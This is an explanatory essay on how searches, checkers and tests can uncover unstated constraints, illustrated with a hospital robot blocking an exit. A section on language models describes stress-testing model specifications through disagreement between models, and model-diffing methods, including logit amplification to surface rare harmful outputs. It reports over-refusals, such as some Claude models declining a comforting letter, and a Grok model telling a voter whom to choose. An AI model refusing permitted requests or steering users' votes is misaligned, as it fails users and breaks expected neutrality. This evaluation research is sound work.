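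Real detectors have to learn the normal distribution from samples. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their conference paper of 2022, ask when this is possible. They call a pair of normal and outlier distributions, mixed in some proportion, a *domain*. Detection is *learnable* over a set of domains if some algorithm $A$, trained on $n$ normal items $S$, satisfies

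$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_D(h)\big] \le \epsilon(n)$$

for every domain $D$ in the set, where $\epsilon(n)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. Here $R_D$ is the expected loss from wrong answers and $\mathcal{H}$ the set of detectors from which the algorithm may choose. In words: with enough normal data, the algorithm comes close to the best available detector, whichever domain it faces.

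Detection is not learnable over the set of all domains, except in the trivial case where all the available detectors flag the same items. Fang and colleagues prove that it remains unlearnable even when normal items and outliers never overlap, if three conditions hold: for every item, some available detector flags it; there is no upper limit on the number of items a detector may accept; and the family of detectors has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of items that the family can label in every possible way. In ordinary supervised learning, a finite VC dimension is usually enough for success.

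Their positive results show that if the items come from a bounded space and there are only finitely many possible normal distributions, detection is learnable exactly when a *compatibility* condition holds. For each normal distribution, a single detector must be nearly optimal on the normal data and on every outlier distribution that might accompany it. It must be a single detector because the algorithm trains only on normal data, so it has to give the same answer in all domains that share those data. In the corridor, the evenly spread waits could accompany outliers in any of the 16 cells. The condition fails there because a detector would have to flag every cell to catch all of these outliers, but flag none to accept the normal waits.

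### What the positive results assume

Detectors often work well in practice, and two papers from 2025 offer theoretical reasons. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) use a weaker standard of success, under which the amount of data needed may vary across domains without a common limit. Even under this standard, a lack of overlap between normal and OOD data is not enough to make detection learnable, because any finite sample fits infinitely many domains. They then add assumptions that make it learnable.

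These assumptions are easiest to understand in the corridor, where the exit is 9 metres from the ward door and a wait is described by a single number, its distance from that door. For each assumption, the last column of the table gives a case in which it is false and the detector accepts a wait at the exit.

| What someone must know in advance | What the detector accepts | When it misses the exit |
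|---|---|---|
| Good and bad waits are always more than a known distance apart, say 2 metres | Anything within 2 metres of a recorded wait | Robots properly wait at 8 metres |
| Good waits fill one unbroken stretch, with a smooth spread of probability | Anything between the outermost recorded waits | Robots properly wait at 3 and at 12 metres |
| The density of good waits changes no faster than a known rate | Places where the estimated density is high enough | Robots often wait right up to the edge of the exit cell |

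Garov and Chaudhuri state that the learning algorithm has the full list of possible domains, but not which one it will face. In the corridor, this means someone has already ruled out most of the ways acceptable and unacceptable waits could be arranged. That is knowledge about $C$, and it counts as part of $W$.

In these theorems, every test item comes from either the normal distribution or the outlier distribution. A novelty search mostly produces a third type of run, new but harmless, such as a wait by the blank wall. A detector that accepts only places within 2 metres of a recorded wait would flag both the blank wall and the exit. Even with a perfect outlier detector, the nurse would still have to find the violation among the flagged runs.

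Mehendale, Challa and colleagues (2025) prove in *Radon-Nikodým Derivative* that anomaly detection is learnable if the share of anomalies in the data is known, the density ratio between these data and an evenly balanced mixture is bounded, and the set of available classifiers is learnable and contains a perfect classifier. However, the training sample in this proof includes labelled anomalies, so someone has already recognised some violations. The method did well on most of 96 data sets, and the neural networks in those tests trained on 15 per cent of the known anomalies.

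### The no-free-lunch theorem for search

These results are easy to confuse with a theorem about search. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) consider a finite set of candidates, each with a score, and a search that looks up the score of one new candidate at a time. Averaged over all possible ways of assigning scores to candidates, every search method, including random choice, performs equally well. If a method beats random choice on some problems, it must do worse on others.

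In the corridor, let the objective function be 1 for the forbidden cell and 0 for the others. If every cell is equally likely to be the forbidden one, the search needs 8.5 runs on average to reach it, whatever order it follows. To do better, it needs information about where exits tend to be. Wolpert and Macready add that a problem's structure helps only if somebody knows it and builds it into the method.

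The usual reply is that nobody faces all possible problems. *A No-Free-Lunch theorem for non-uniform distributions of target functions* (2004) states that search methods tie on average over a set of equally weighted problems if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that reshuffling the costs among the candidates always yields another problem in the set. The 16 corridor problems satisfy this condition, but sets of practical problems are unlikely to. If exits were always at one end of a corridor, a search that began at the ends would find them sooner than one that began in the middle.

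This reply doesn't affect the data processing inequality, which holds for any distribution of $C$ and doesn't average over all problems. The two results also concern different tasks. The no-free-lunch theorem is about how soon a search will produce a hit, and it assumes the search is given each candidate's score as soon as it looks, so the search doesn't have to recognise a hit itself. A search for an unwritten constraint gets no such score, so it could be extremely good at choosing where to look and still be unable to tell that it had found anything.

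### Is the argument trivial?

The inequality is elementary, and nobody expects a program to report facts that have no connection to its inputs. In practice, though, it is often far from obvious where a constraint is encoded and whether the search can read it there.

Suppose the simulator's wall images include a green sign above the exit. $W$ then contains all 4 bits, because moving the exit would move the sign, but a search that reads only the robot's coordinates can't use those bits. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted encrypted messages. In Shannon's theory, these carry a lot of information about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they carry practically none for anyone with realistic resources and no key.

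Xu and colleagues measure the difference by restricting the reader to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction methods. Let $H_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid W)$ be the lowest average surprise about $C$ that any method in $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve when it has $W$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(C)$ the lowest it can achieve without $W$. The usable information is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(W \to C) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(C) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid W).$$

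With no restriction on the methods, this is ordinary mutual information. For methods that use only coordinates, the sign contributes nothing. Once the engineers add a program that finds exit signs in images, the usable information can rise to 4 bits, although $W$ contains the same images as before. (Somebody also has to supply the rule that a sign marks a cell to keep clear, since the formula assumes that the reader already knows how $W$ and $C$ are related.)

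Xu and colleagues describe this rise as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the same measure to test data sets, describes it as no violation, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. Both accept that computation can increase usable information, so they differ only in wording. But Xu and colleagues also prove that if $W$ and $C$ are independent, the usable information is zero for every set of methods. An engineer who hopes that a search will reveal an unwritten rule should therefore be able to name the file, person or data set that would have been different under a different rule, and the part of the program that would detect the difference.

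### Deriving a constraint from general premises

Another objection is that people work out rules they have never seen written down. Suppose the specification contains the general requirement "people must be able to escape a fire", and the simulator models the building and its doors. Neither contains an instruction to keep a particular cell clear, but anyone who thinks about both will conclude that the cell must be kept clear.

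Engineers can do this reasoning by brute force in a simulator. They place the robot in each of the 16 cells in turn, start a simulated fire, and count how many people get out. Everyone escapes except when the robot is in the one cell where it blocks the door and traps people. The program therefore detects the violation as well as producing it, without anyone having written down the constraint.

This is consistent with the inequality. Moving the door in the building model would move the blocked cell, so $W$ contained the 4 bits from the start. The search still discovered something, because the inequality doesn't include the amount of computation needed. Under it, a constraint counts as present in $W$ even if extracting it would take a thousand years.

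Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, regard this as a serious gap in the classical theory. Their main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess at a superhuman level from the rules and a learning algorithm, with no human games. The rules and the algorithm can both be described briefly, so by the classical measures AlphaZero learned almost nothing, but it ended up with megabytes of learned strategy. Mathematicians also derive new knowledge from axioms.

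Finzi and colleagues propose measuring information relative to an observer with limited computing power. They call the structure such an observer can extract *epiplexity*, and show that computation can increase it. In one experiment, they trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Each cell is on or off and changes according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. The experiment compared three equally short rules for these changes. The models soon learned everything there was to learn under one rule and made no progress under another. Under the third, the models kept improving with more computation, because the rule produces complex patterns that can be learned gradually.

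Deriving specific rules from general requirements is the most promising way to find unwritten constraints by search, because a few general requirements could cover many rules that nobody has time to list. But for a rule about fire exits, for example, the simulator has to include fires, doors and people trying to leave, and someone has to write down the general requirement that everyone must get out. Once that requirement is in the specification, the search is ordinary falsification and does not need surprise to recognise the failure.

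Some constraints also don't follow from any general premise in $W$. AlphaZero could work out an opening from the rules of chess, but not whether a tournament allows phones in the playing hall. Similarly, the ward staff may want a cell clear because they park a linen cart there every morning. If neither the cart nor the habit is in the simulator, the search can't find that constraint, however much computing it uses.

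### Contradictions, questions and consequences

A search can sometimes find an error without an outside standard of what is right when its inputs contradict each other. Suppose $W$ contains two floor plans, one showing the exit at cell 4 and the other showing it at cell 9. A program that compares them can report that at least one is wrong. Programmers use the same idea to find mistakes in code.

The comparison doesn't show which plan is wrong. If exactly one plan is up to date, and each is equally likely to be that one, $W$ carries 3 of the 4 bits, and the missing bit is the choice between the two cells. Somebody also has to tell the program that the two plans should agree, because a difference between plans of different floors wouldn't indicate an error.

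All of this assumes that $W$ is fixed. *Reverse Data-Processing Theorems and Computational Second Laws* (Buscemi, 2016) builds on information theorist Thomas Cover's comparison of the data processing inequality to the second law of thermodynamics. The inequality applies to "computationally isolated" systems, which have no access to an external memory, just as the second law applies to systems that exchange no heat with their surroundings. Buscemi also proves the converse, that a system is computationally isolated if such inequalities hold for it.

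A search that can question people is not isolated. If $A$ stands for the answers it receives, the limit becomes

$$I(C;O) \le I(C;W) + I(C;A \mid W),$$

where the last term is what the answers add to the information already in $W$. A yes-or-no answer adds at most 1 bit, so the search needs at least four questions to find the forbidden cell. If it shows the nurse one run at a time and asks whether anything is wrong, it will need about eight questions on average, because most of her answers will be "no" and each "no" eliminates only one cell. If it shows her eight runs at once and asks whether anything is wrong in any of them, each answer halves the possibilities, and four questions are enough. Choosing what to ask is therefore a useful job for a search, even when all the information about the constraint comes from the nurse.

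Real consequences can serve the same purpose. If the hospital tries the robot out on the ward, staff may push it away from the exit, or people may bump into it during a fire drill. Where these events happen depends on where the exit is, so a record of them adds to $W$. A simulated fire drill adds nothing to $W$, because everything in it follows from the simulator and the random numbers the search already had.

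## What can be learned from the system's own code, its simulator and other versions of it?

The system's code, its simulator and other versions of it contain many constraints that aren't in any specification, and programs can extract some of them. These sources take little effort to obtain because the engineers usually have them already. But they tend to come from people who worked on the same problem with the same documents, so they often have the same gaps.

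### What the platform enforces

The platform a program runs on provides some checks. An operating system stops a program that tries to access memory not assigned to it, and testers can add instructions that halt the program when it reads past the end of a list or uses memory it has already released. To catch deadlocks, in which two parts of a program wait for each other forever, testers often set a time limit and treat any run that exceeds it as stuck. These checks are called implicit oracles, and they work the same way whether the program controls a hospital robot or runs a spreadsheet. A simulator can add physical checks, such as whether two solid bodies overlap or an arm has bent beyond its range.

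General checks like these can expose very specific flaws. Lee and colleagues ran their stress tests on encounters between three aircraft, with near mid-air collisions as the only failure, and found one in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of them, all three aircraft had received an instruction to fly at the same climb rate, so they closed in on each other without gaining any vertical separation. The cause was that the collision avoidance systems coordinate in pairs, and each aircraft had received conflicting messages from the other two. Nobody had told the search anything about coordination messages. (The developers already knew about the flaw and were working on it.)

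A simulator's collision check does not detect a robot blocking an emergency exit, because a robot waiting in front of the exit overlaps nothing. If the simulator represents the exit as part of the wall, moving the exit changes none of the simulator's signals. A hinged door would help only if something in the simulation opened it into the robot.

Gaps in a simulator can also make some failures look more likely than they are. Real collision avoidance systems warn pilots about nearby aircraft well before telling them to manoeuvre, but Lee and colleagues' simulator left out the effect of these warnings. Their search found near collisions in which one aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards another. Lee and colleagues consider such cases even rarer than their model predicts, because a pilot who has had a warning is less likely to manoeuvre that way.

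### Rules that programmers follow but never write down

The code contains far more of the system's own rules than the platform does. In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001), Engler, Chen and colleagues describe checkers that infer rules from an operating system's code and then look for places that break them. In the researchers' experience, the biggest obstacle to finding bugs was knowing which rules to check. Most of the rules in Linux came from the uncoordinated work of hundreds or thousands of developers, with almost no documentation.

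Each checker starts from a *rule template*, a sentence with blanks such as "⟨a⟩ must be paired with ⟨b⟩". The checker fills the blanks with names from the code, such as those of the functions that take and release a lock. The evidence for or against a rule comes from what Engler and colleagues call beliefs, which are assumptions the programmer must have made, or may have made, when writing a line.

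Their simplest example of a belief the programmer *must* hold involves pointers. A pointer is a variable that holds the address of data, or "null" if there is none, and using a null pointer can crash the system. Using a pointer therefore implies that the programmer believed it was not null, while testing whether it is null implies that the programmer thought it might be. The checker records these beliefs for each pointer and follows them along every path through a function. One Linux driver tested whether a pointer called "card" was null and, if it was, printed an error message that included a number read from "card". These two beliefs contradict each other, so the checker can report an error without information about what a card is or which belief is right.

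Other lines show only what the programmer *may* believe. A lock prevents two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. If a line changes a variable while the program holds a lock, the programmer may have meant the lock to protect that variable, or the variable may just happen to be there. Engler and colleagues give an invented example with one lock and two variables. The code uses variable *a* four times, three of them with the lock held, and variable *b* three times, only once with the lock held. The checker provisionally treats "the lock protects *a*" and "the lock protects *b*" as rules, counts how often the code keeps each one, and ranks the violations by

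$$z = \frac{e/n - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of places where the rule applies, $e$ the number where the code keeps it, and $p_0$ an expected rate, usually 0.9. The score is −1 for *a* and −3.3 for *b*, so the one unprotected use of *a* is the better suspect. Real code provides much more evidence. A rule that the code keeps 999 times out of 1,000 scores 10.4, which puts the single exception near the top of the list, while 99 out of 100 scores only 3. People read the list from the top and stop when too many of the entries turn out to be false alarms.

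The checkers found hundreds of errors in Linux and OpenBSD, another operating system, and many of them led to corrections.

| Rule | Evidence | Errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not use a pointer after finding that it is null | Contradiction | 79 | 26 |
| Do not use a pointer and only then test whether it is null | Contradiction | 102 | 4 |
| Do not test a pointer whose state is already known | Contradiction | 24 | 10 |
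| Do not directly use an address supplied by a user's program | Contradiction | 35 | 19, with one of three systems not counted |
| Check the result of a function that can fail | Frequency | 195 | 37 |
| Do not use memory after giving it back | Frequency | 23 | 11 |
| Follow one call with its partner, such as lock with unlock | Frequency | 23 | 11 |

The checker led Engler and colleagues to a kind of error they had never imagined. When a Linux function that reserved memory failed, it returned an error code disguised as an address instead of null, and callers had to detect this with a special test. One caller used the special test, and the checker wrongly flagged it for not testing for null. The researchers looked for the reason and found that another caller did test for null. If the reservation failed, that caller would write data to a meaningless address and corrupt the computer's memory.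 The checker had found an inconsistency between the two callers but flagged the correct one, and people worked out which was at fault.

This is the best evidence in this section that a search can find rules nobody specified. By Engler and colleagues' count, the checkers found ten to a hundred times more rule instances than the researchers had previously listed by hand. But people still wrote the templates, and the checkers can't find a rule that fits none of them. They could detect the strange error above because it fell under the template "check the result of function ⟨f⟩ for failure". To find a rule about emergency exits, a checker would need a template about places and code that refers to them.

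The frequency method also relies on programmers being right most of the time. Suppose the hospital robot's software has 50 places where it makes the robot wait, and in 49 of them it first calls a function that checks for exits nearby, so the 50th stands out. If none of the 50 makes that call, because nobody thought of exits, the checker infers no rule and reports nothing. Copying code makes this worse. Engler and colleagues found one locking mistake that somebody had copied into four other drivers. If 1 caller in 100 omits a check, the rule scores 3, but if programmers copy the faulty code until 20 of the 100 omit it, the score falls to −3.3 and the errors rank lower on the list.

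Some rules about what must exist can catch an omission even when it is made throughout the code. For example, every lock must protect something, so a lock that seems to protect nothing points to a mistake in the code or in the analysis. This rule also depends on somebody knowing that locks exist to protect things.

### Rules inferred from runs

Some programs infer rules from what the system does when it runs. Daikon, as Engler and colleagues describe it, starts with simple hypotheses, such as that a variable never changes or is always smaller than another, and discards each one as soon as a run contradicts it. If the hospital robot has always waited within 8 metres of the ward door, such a tool could infer a limit of 8 metres. A wait at the exit would then break the rule, but so would a harmless wait by the blank wall opposite. A single earlier wait at the exit would have removed the rule,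 whereas a frequency ranking can tolerate a few exceptions. When Engler and colleagues were writing, Daikon mainly helped people understand programs and had found very few errors.

*Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models* (Jin, Donzé et al., 2015) combined this idea with falsification. An engineer supplies a temporal-logic template with blanks, such as "the robot never waits longer than τ seconds". The program finds the smallest τ that fits the runs so far, say 40, and a falsification tool then searches the simulator for a longer wait. If the tool finds a wait of 55 seconds, the program raises τ to 55, and the process repeats until the tool finds no counterexample. The method helped reveal a bug in a prototype controller for a diesel engine. However, a mined requirement describes what the controller does, so if the robot habitually waits in front of the exit, the requirement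 will permit this unless a person reads it and objects.

### Comparison with a second system

Another system that does the same job may avoid something that the system under test does. Differential stress testing, which Lee and colleagues developed as an extension of adaptive stress testing, looks for likely situations in which one system fails and another does not. It runs two copies of the simulator in parallel, one with the system under test and the other with a baseline system. Both copies start from the same random seed, so they produce the same disturbances until the two systems begin to behave differently. For each copy $i$, let $g_i$ be the reward that ordinary adaptive stress testing gives at the end of a run, either the bonus for a failure or minus the miss distance. The search receives

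$$g_1 - g_2$$

in total for the two outcomes, plus the log-probabilities of the disturbances along the way. It therefore earns most when the tested system fails, the baseline stays well clear of failure, and the disturbances are likely.

Lee and colleagues used this method to compare a prototype of ACAS X with TCAS, the older collision avoidance system that it was due to replace. They searched 2,700 encounters between two aircraft and kept the ten best paths from each, or 27,000 in all. In 28 of these paths, from 10 different starting situations, the aircraft came dangerously close under ACAS X but not under TCAS. When they swapped the roles of the two systems, they found 39 near collisions under TCAS that ACAS X avoided, from 22 starting situations. This fits much larger simulation studies, in which ACAS X was safer overall.

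The individual cases are more informative than the totals. In one, two aircraft were climbing and descending towards each other at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X told both to level off, but they passed each other's altitude before the pilots could respond. It then strengthened its earlier instructions, which now brought the aircraft closer together. In the same encounter, TCAS gave no instructions and the aircraft passed safely. Lee and colleagues relate this to a design choice that makes ACAS X alert later than TCAS to avoid unnecessary alarms, which can occasionally make things worse when aircraft climb or descend fast. All 28 cases were very unlikely to occur in practice.

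The baseline shows which failures were avoidable, but a person still defines what counts as a failure. If both systems fail, the two bonuses cancel out. The flaw in three-aircraft coordination, for instance, concerned the developers of both TCAS and ACAS X. An ordinary stress test of ACAS X found it, but a differential search isn't directed toward encounters in which both systems fail.

Engineers could drop the definition of failure and reward the search for any difference in behaviour between the old and new versions. Suppose the hospital's old robot always waited by the ward door, while the new one sometimes waits in front of the exit. The comparison would flag this, along with every harmless difference. Whether the old robot's behaviour reflects a rule against blocking exits depends on why it waited by the door. If its engineers chose the spot after complaints about blocked exits, they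 would have chosen another spot if the exit had been by the ward door. If the robot waited there because its charger was there, it would have done so wherever the exit was, and the comparison found the violation by luck.

### Disagreement among language models

Language models are easy to compare in this way because many models can answer the same question. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) used disagreement between models to look for gaps in the written specifications that developers train models to follow.

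The study began with 3,307 values that Claude, Anthropic's language model, had expressed in real conversations. It drew 150,000 random pairs of these values and used language models to write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. One request asked for a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored how far each answer favoured each value, from 0 for strong opposition to 6 for strong support. Disagreement on a request was measured by calculating the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value and taking the larger of the two. Of about 300,000 distinct requests, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement among most of the models.

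In one study, researchers tested whether disagreement between models pointed to problems in a specification. They used five OpenAI models and OpenAI's published specification, the only detailed one then available. Three language models judged every response against it, and the majority decided. The judges flagged all five responses as non-compliant or unclear for 1.1 per cent of a random sample of requests, and for 5.1 per cent of requests where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. When requests were grouped by how much these models disagreed, the rate rose from 0.7 per cent in the lowest group to 9.7 per cent in the highest. If five quite different responses all break the rules, the rules may be impossible to satisfy. In one case, refusing the request broke the instruction to assume good intentions, and answering it broke the safety rules.

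The finding most relevant to unwritten constraints comes from a case in which every answer complied with the specification. A user in a dangerous situation asked how to build weapons for self-defence. All five models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves. Most people would probably prefer the answers that included these suggestions, but the specification did not distinguish between them and the plain refusals. The disagreement between models revealed the missing rule because some of them already behaved as if it existed.

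But it did not show which models were right. Zhang and colleagues also looked at outliers, answers whose scores differed by at least 4 points from those of at least nine other models. Some were too permissive, as when Grok 4 told an undecided voter to choose Kamala Harris, and others were too cautious, as when some Claude models refused to write a comforting letter in the voice of a user's dead father. The judges were not a firm standard either, since any two of them agreed on between 68 and 77 per cent of the answers, and their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

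A search guided by disagreement also misses any behaviour the models share. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. According to Zhang and colleagues, this broke the specification's rule that the model should present any point of view on request. That reading of the rule is debatable, but the search would score the case low either way.

### New versions against old ones

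Developers who release a new model can use the model it replaces as a baseline. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, point out that standard evaluations test only what their designers had in mind and can miss unexpected changes between versions. *Model diffing* looks for systematic differences between two models without a list of what to look for. Some methods use a language model to describe the differences in words, while others look for interpretable features in the models' internal activity. Kempf and colleagues found that an improved language-model method did about as well as a feature-based one, and usually described differences at a more abstract level.

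*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the internal approach to models with different designs. Without supervision, it found features including one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in two models based on the Chinese Qwen series, and one for American exceptionalism in a Llama model from Meta. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) presents this method as a way round the limits of fixed benchmarks, but whether either feature is a fault still depends on what people expect of a model.

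Some differences are too rare to show up in a reasonable number of tests. Goodfire, an AI research company, proposes exaggerating them. At each step, a language model gives every possible next word or word fragment a score, called a logit, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. If $\ell_{\text{before}}$ and $\ell_{\text{after}}$ are the logits before and after a round of training, the method generates text from

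$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}}), \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

Suppose a model chooses between a harmful and a harmless word, and training raises the harmful word's logit from 12 below the harmless word's to 8 below. The model now picks the harmful word about once in 3,000 times. Amplifying the change with $\alpha = 1$ shrinks the gap to 4, and the harmful word appears about once in 56 times, often enough for a tester to see it. If the gap had already been 8 before training and stayed there, amplification would have changed nothing, however harmful the word was.

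Comparing models easily produces false alarms, because any two models differ in many small ways. The automated auditor in *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* questions a pair of models for up to ten turns, then must report either a difference backed by specific evidence or that it found no difference.

Developers also notice regressions in ordinary use. Willison (2026) relays a report that two newer Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes add invented fields when calling a file-editing tool, while older Claude models do not. The tool rejects such calls because they do not match its written format, so the error could be recognised without comparing models. The comparison with older models made the error surprising, because it showed that the newer ones were worse at this.

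A company can also compare a system with its own past behaviour. *Simulation-Driven Automated End-to-End Test and Oracle Inference* (Tuli et al., 2023) describes a tool at Meta that turns logs of reported posts into tests. If a report and a reviewer's decision once led the platform to delete a post, the same report and decision should lead to deletion again in a simulation. From 3 million log entries, the tool produced 39 tests reliable enough for regular use. They mainly catch changes that break existing behaviour. The method assumes that the human reviewers judged the posts correctly, so a mistake they made consistently would become the expected result.

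### Omissions that several versions share

Comparing versions is less useful the more often they make the same mistake. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped that shared mistakes would be rare. They proposed *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program independently and the system uses the majority output. Some also proposed testing the versions against each other and counting an output as correct whenever they agreed.

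In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random cases, where its output was compared with that of a thoroughly tested 28th program. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

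If $p_i$ is the failure rate of version $i$ and failures are independent, the probability that at least two versions fail on the same case is

$$P = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \ne i} (1-p_j).$$

*Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post about the experiment and its successors, gives the expected number of such cases as 127. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, about 100 standard deviations more. In two cases, eight versions failed at once.

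About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. Some were omissions. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot to check for 180. Programs from both universities had some of the same faults, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several with others. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people go wrong in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

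Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result concerned one small program, and that it showed only that calculations based on independence overstate the reliability of N-version programming, not that the technique is useless. Supporters of the technique still criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers stress that they had tested only one hypothesis, that failures are statistically independent.

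Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They combined five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the acceptance tests. At least two programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with an expected 115. Most of the faults concerned the specification's test of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the first circle has a radius of 13 and the second a radius of 5. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs by agents from different companies.

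Majority voting still helped. Single programs failed 387 times on average, and groups of three failed 131 times. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed 419 times. Voting removes mistakes that one program makes alone, but not those that two of the three share. Ron and colleagues list shared training data, the shared specification and related models among the possible causes of the common failures, but their experiment does not separate these causes.

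Both experiments had a correct program to compare with. Knight and Leveson acknowledge that a fault common to all 28 programs, including the standard, would have gone undetected. They thought this very unlikely, and it probably was for a geometry problem with a detailed specification. The danger is greater with an unwritten constraint, because all the versions start from a specification that leaves it out. A version can respect the constraint only if its makers or its training data supplied it.

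Suppose each of three models has a 10 per cent chance of missing such a constraint. If they miss it independently, all three do so in 0.1 per cent of cases. But if half of each model's misses come from a shared gap in their training data, all three miss it together in at least 5 per cent of cases. All three robots then wait in front of the emergency exit, so comparing them shows no difference, and adding a fourth robot with the same gap does not help.

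## What do records of ordinary behaviour encode, and what do they leave out?

Records of ordinary behaviour can encode a rule that nobody stated, because when people follow the rule, the actions it forbids are missing from the record. A program can interpret that absence only if it has some idea of what people would have done without the rule. Actions can also be missing for other reasons, and a violation that people commit often enough will look normal.

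### A gap in the corridor log

Suppose that before the hospital bought its robot, porters brought the medicines on a trolley, and a tracker recorded every cell where the trolley stopped. The porters kept the cell in front of the emergency exit clear, so the log contains no stops there. If the exit had been elsewhere, the empty cell would have been too, so the log encodes the constraint. However, the log has to come from this hospital or record positions relative to the exits, because pooled logs from different hospitals would include stops in every cell.

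If the trolley stops in each of the 15 permitted cells in 5 per cent of runs, the probability that a given permitted cell is still empty after $n$ runs is $0.95^n$. After 50 runs this is 0.077, so about one permitted cell ($15 \times 0.077 \approx 1.2$) will be empty by chance, alongside the forbidden one. If stops in different cells are independent, a program that picks one of the empty cells at random will find the forbidden cell 59 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent without the log. The 50 runs therefore supply about 3 of the 4 bits needed to identify the forbidden cell. After 200 runs, the chance that any permitted cell is still empty is about 1 in 1,900.

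The calculation depends on the 5 per cent figure. If porters stopped in some corner in only 1 per cent of runs, because there is no room nearby to deliver to, that corner would have a 13 per cent chance of being empty after 200 runs. If it were empty, nothing in the log would distinguish it from the exit. An empty cell is evidence of a rule only if people would otherwise have used it, so the reference model has to include an estimate of how often they would have done so.

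### Learned predictions of traffic

Roads vary too much for anyone to count visits to every cell. Instead, a program can learn from recorded traffic to predict what road users will do next, then measure how far they depart from the prediction. In *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023), Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström applied this idea to recordings from the cars of Waymo, the self-driving company where they worked.

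The predictor is a neural network that takes in the lane layout, the traffic lights and the recent movements of nearby road users. For each road user, it returns several possible paths with a probability for each. Each position on a path has a two-dimensional bell curve around it, which gets wider further into the future. Adding up a road user's curves for one moment, weighted by the probabilities of their paths, gives a distribution over where the road user will be at that moment.

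Measuring surprise from these predictions requires choosing how old the prediction should be. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues call this age the *history window*, $h$. With a window of one second, the program compares a car's current position with the distribution it predicted for this moment one second ago. Other measures also need a *lookahead*, $z$, because they compare two predictions for the moment $z$ seconds from now, one made $h$ seconds ago and one made now. Comparing predictions can register an action earlier, because sudden braking changes a car's predicted position before it has much effect on the actual one.

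The researchers found Shannon surprise awkward to use on the road. It is above zero even when the most likely thing happens, and for a continuous quantity such as position it depends on the size of the bins into which someone divides the road. They proposed *Residual Information* instead:

$$h_r(x) = \log \frac{\max_{x'} p(x')}{p(x)},$$

where $p$ is the predicted distribution and $x$ the observed outcome. Suppose the predictor gives a car a 95 per cent chance of staying in its lane and a 5 per cent chance of cutting in. Staying scores zero and cutting in scores 4.2 bits. If the car has its indicator on and the chances are 55 and 45 per cent, the less likely outcome scores only 0.3 bits. The measure needs no bins, although it still depends on the choice of variables, because it compares densities at two different points.

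The *Antithesis* measure is a version of Bayesian surprise that counts only outcomes that were improbable beforehand and have since become more probable. If a car has been driving along a motorway with its indicator on, the driver might be about to change lanes or might have forgotten to switch it off. Ordinary Bayesian surprise rises when either possibility is ruled out, but Antithesis is designed to stay at zero because neither was improbable beforehand.

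Dinparastdjadid and colleagues tried the measures on two events. In one, a car suddenly cut in front of the car to its left. In the other, a car braked to an abrupt stop in the middle of a right turn, and the driver behind had to react. They looked for a peak in surprise about 5 seconds into the first recording and 5.5 seconds into the second. A longer history window made the peaks in Antithesis higher and earlier, while the lookahead had no consistent effect. They call the work a proof of concept, and they chose both events for their surprising manoeuvres, so the results provide little evidence of how often the measures would raise a false alarm. The researchers also leave open how to filter out surprises that don't matter, such as a car that stops unexpectedly on a parallel road.

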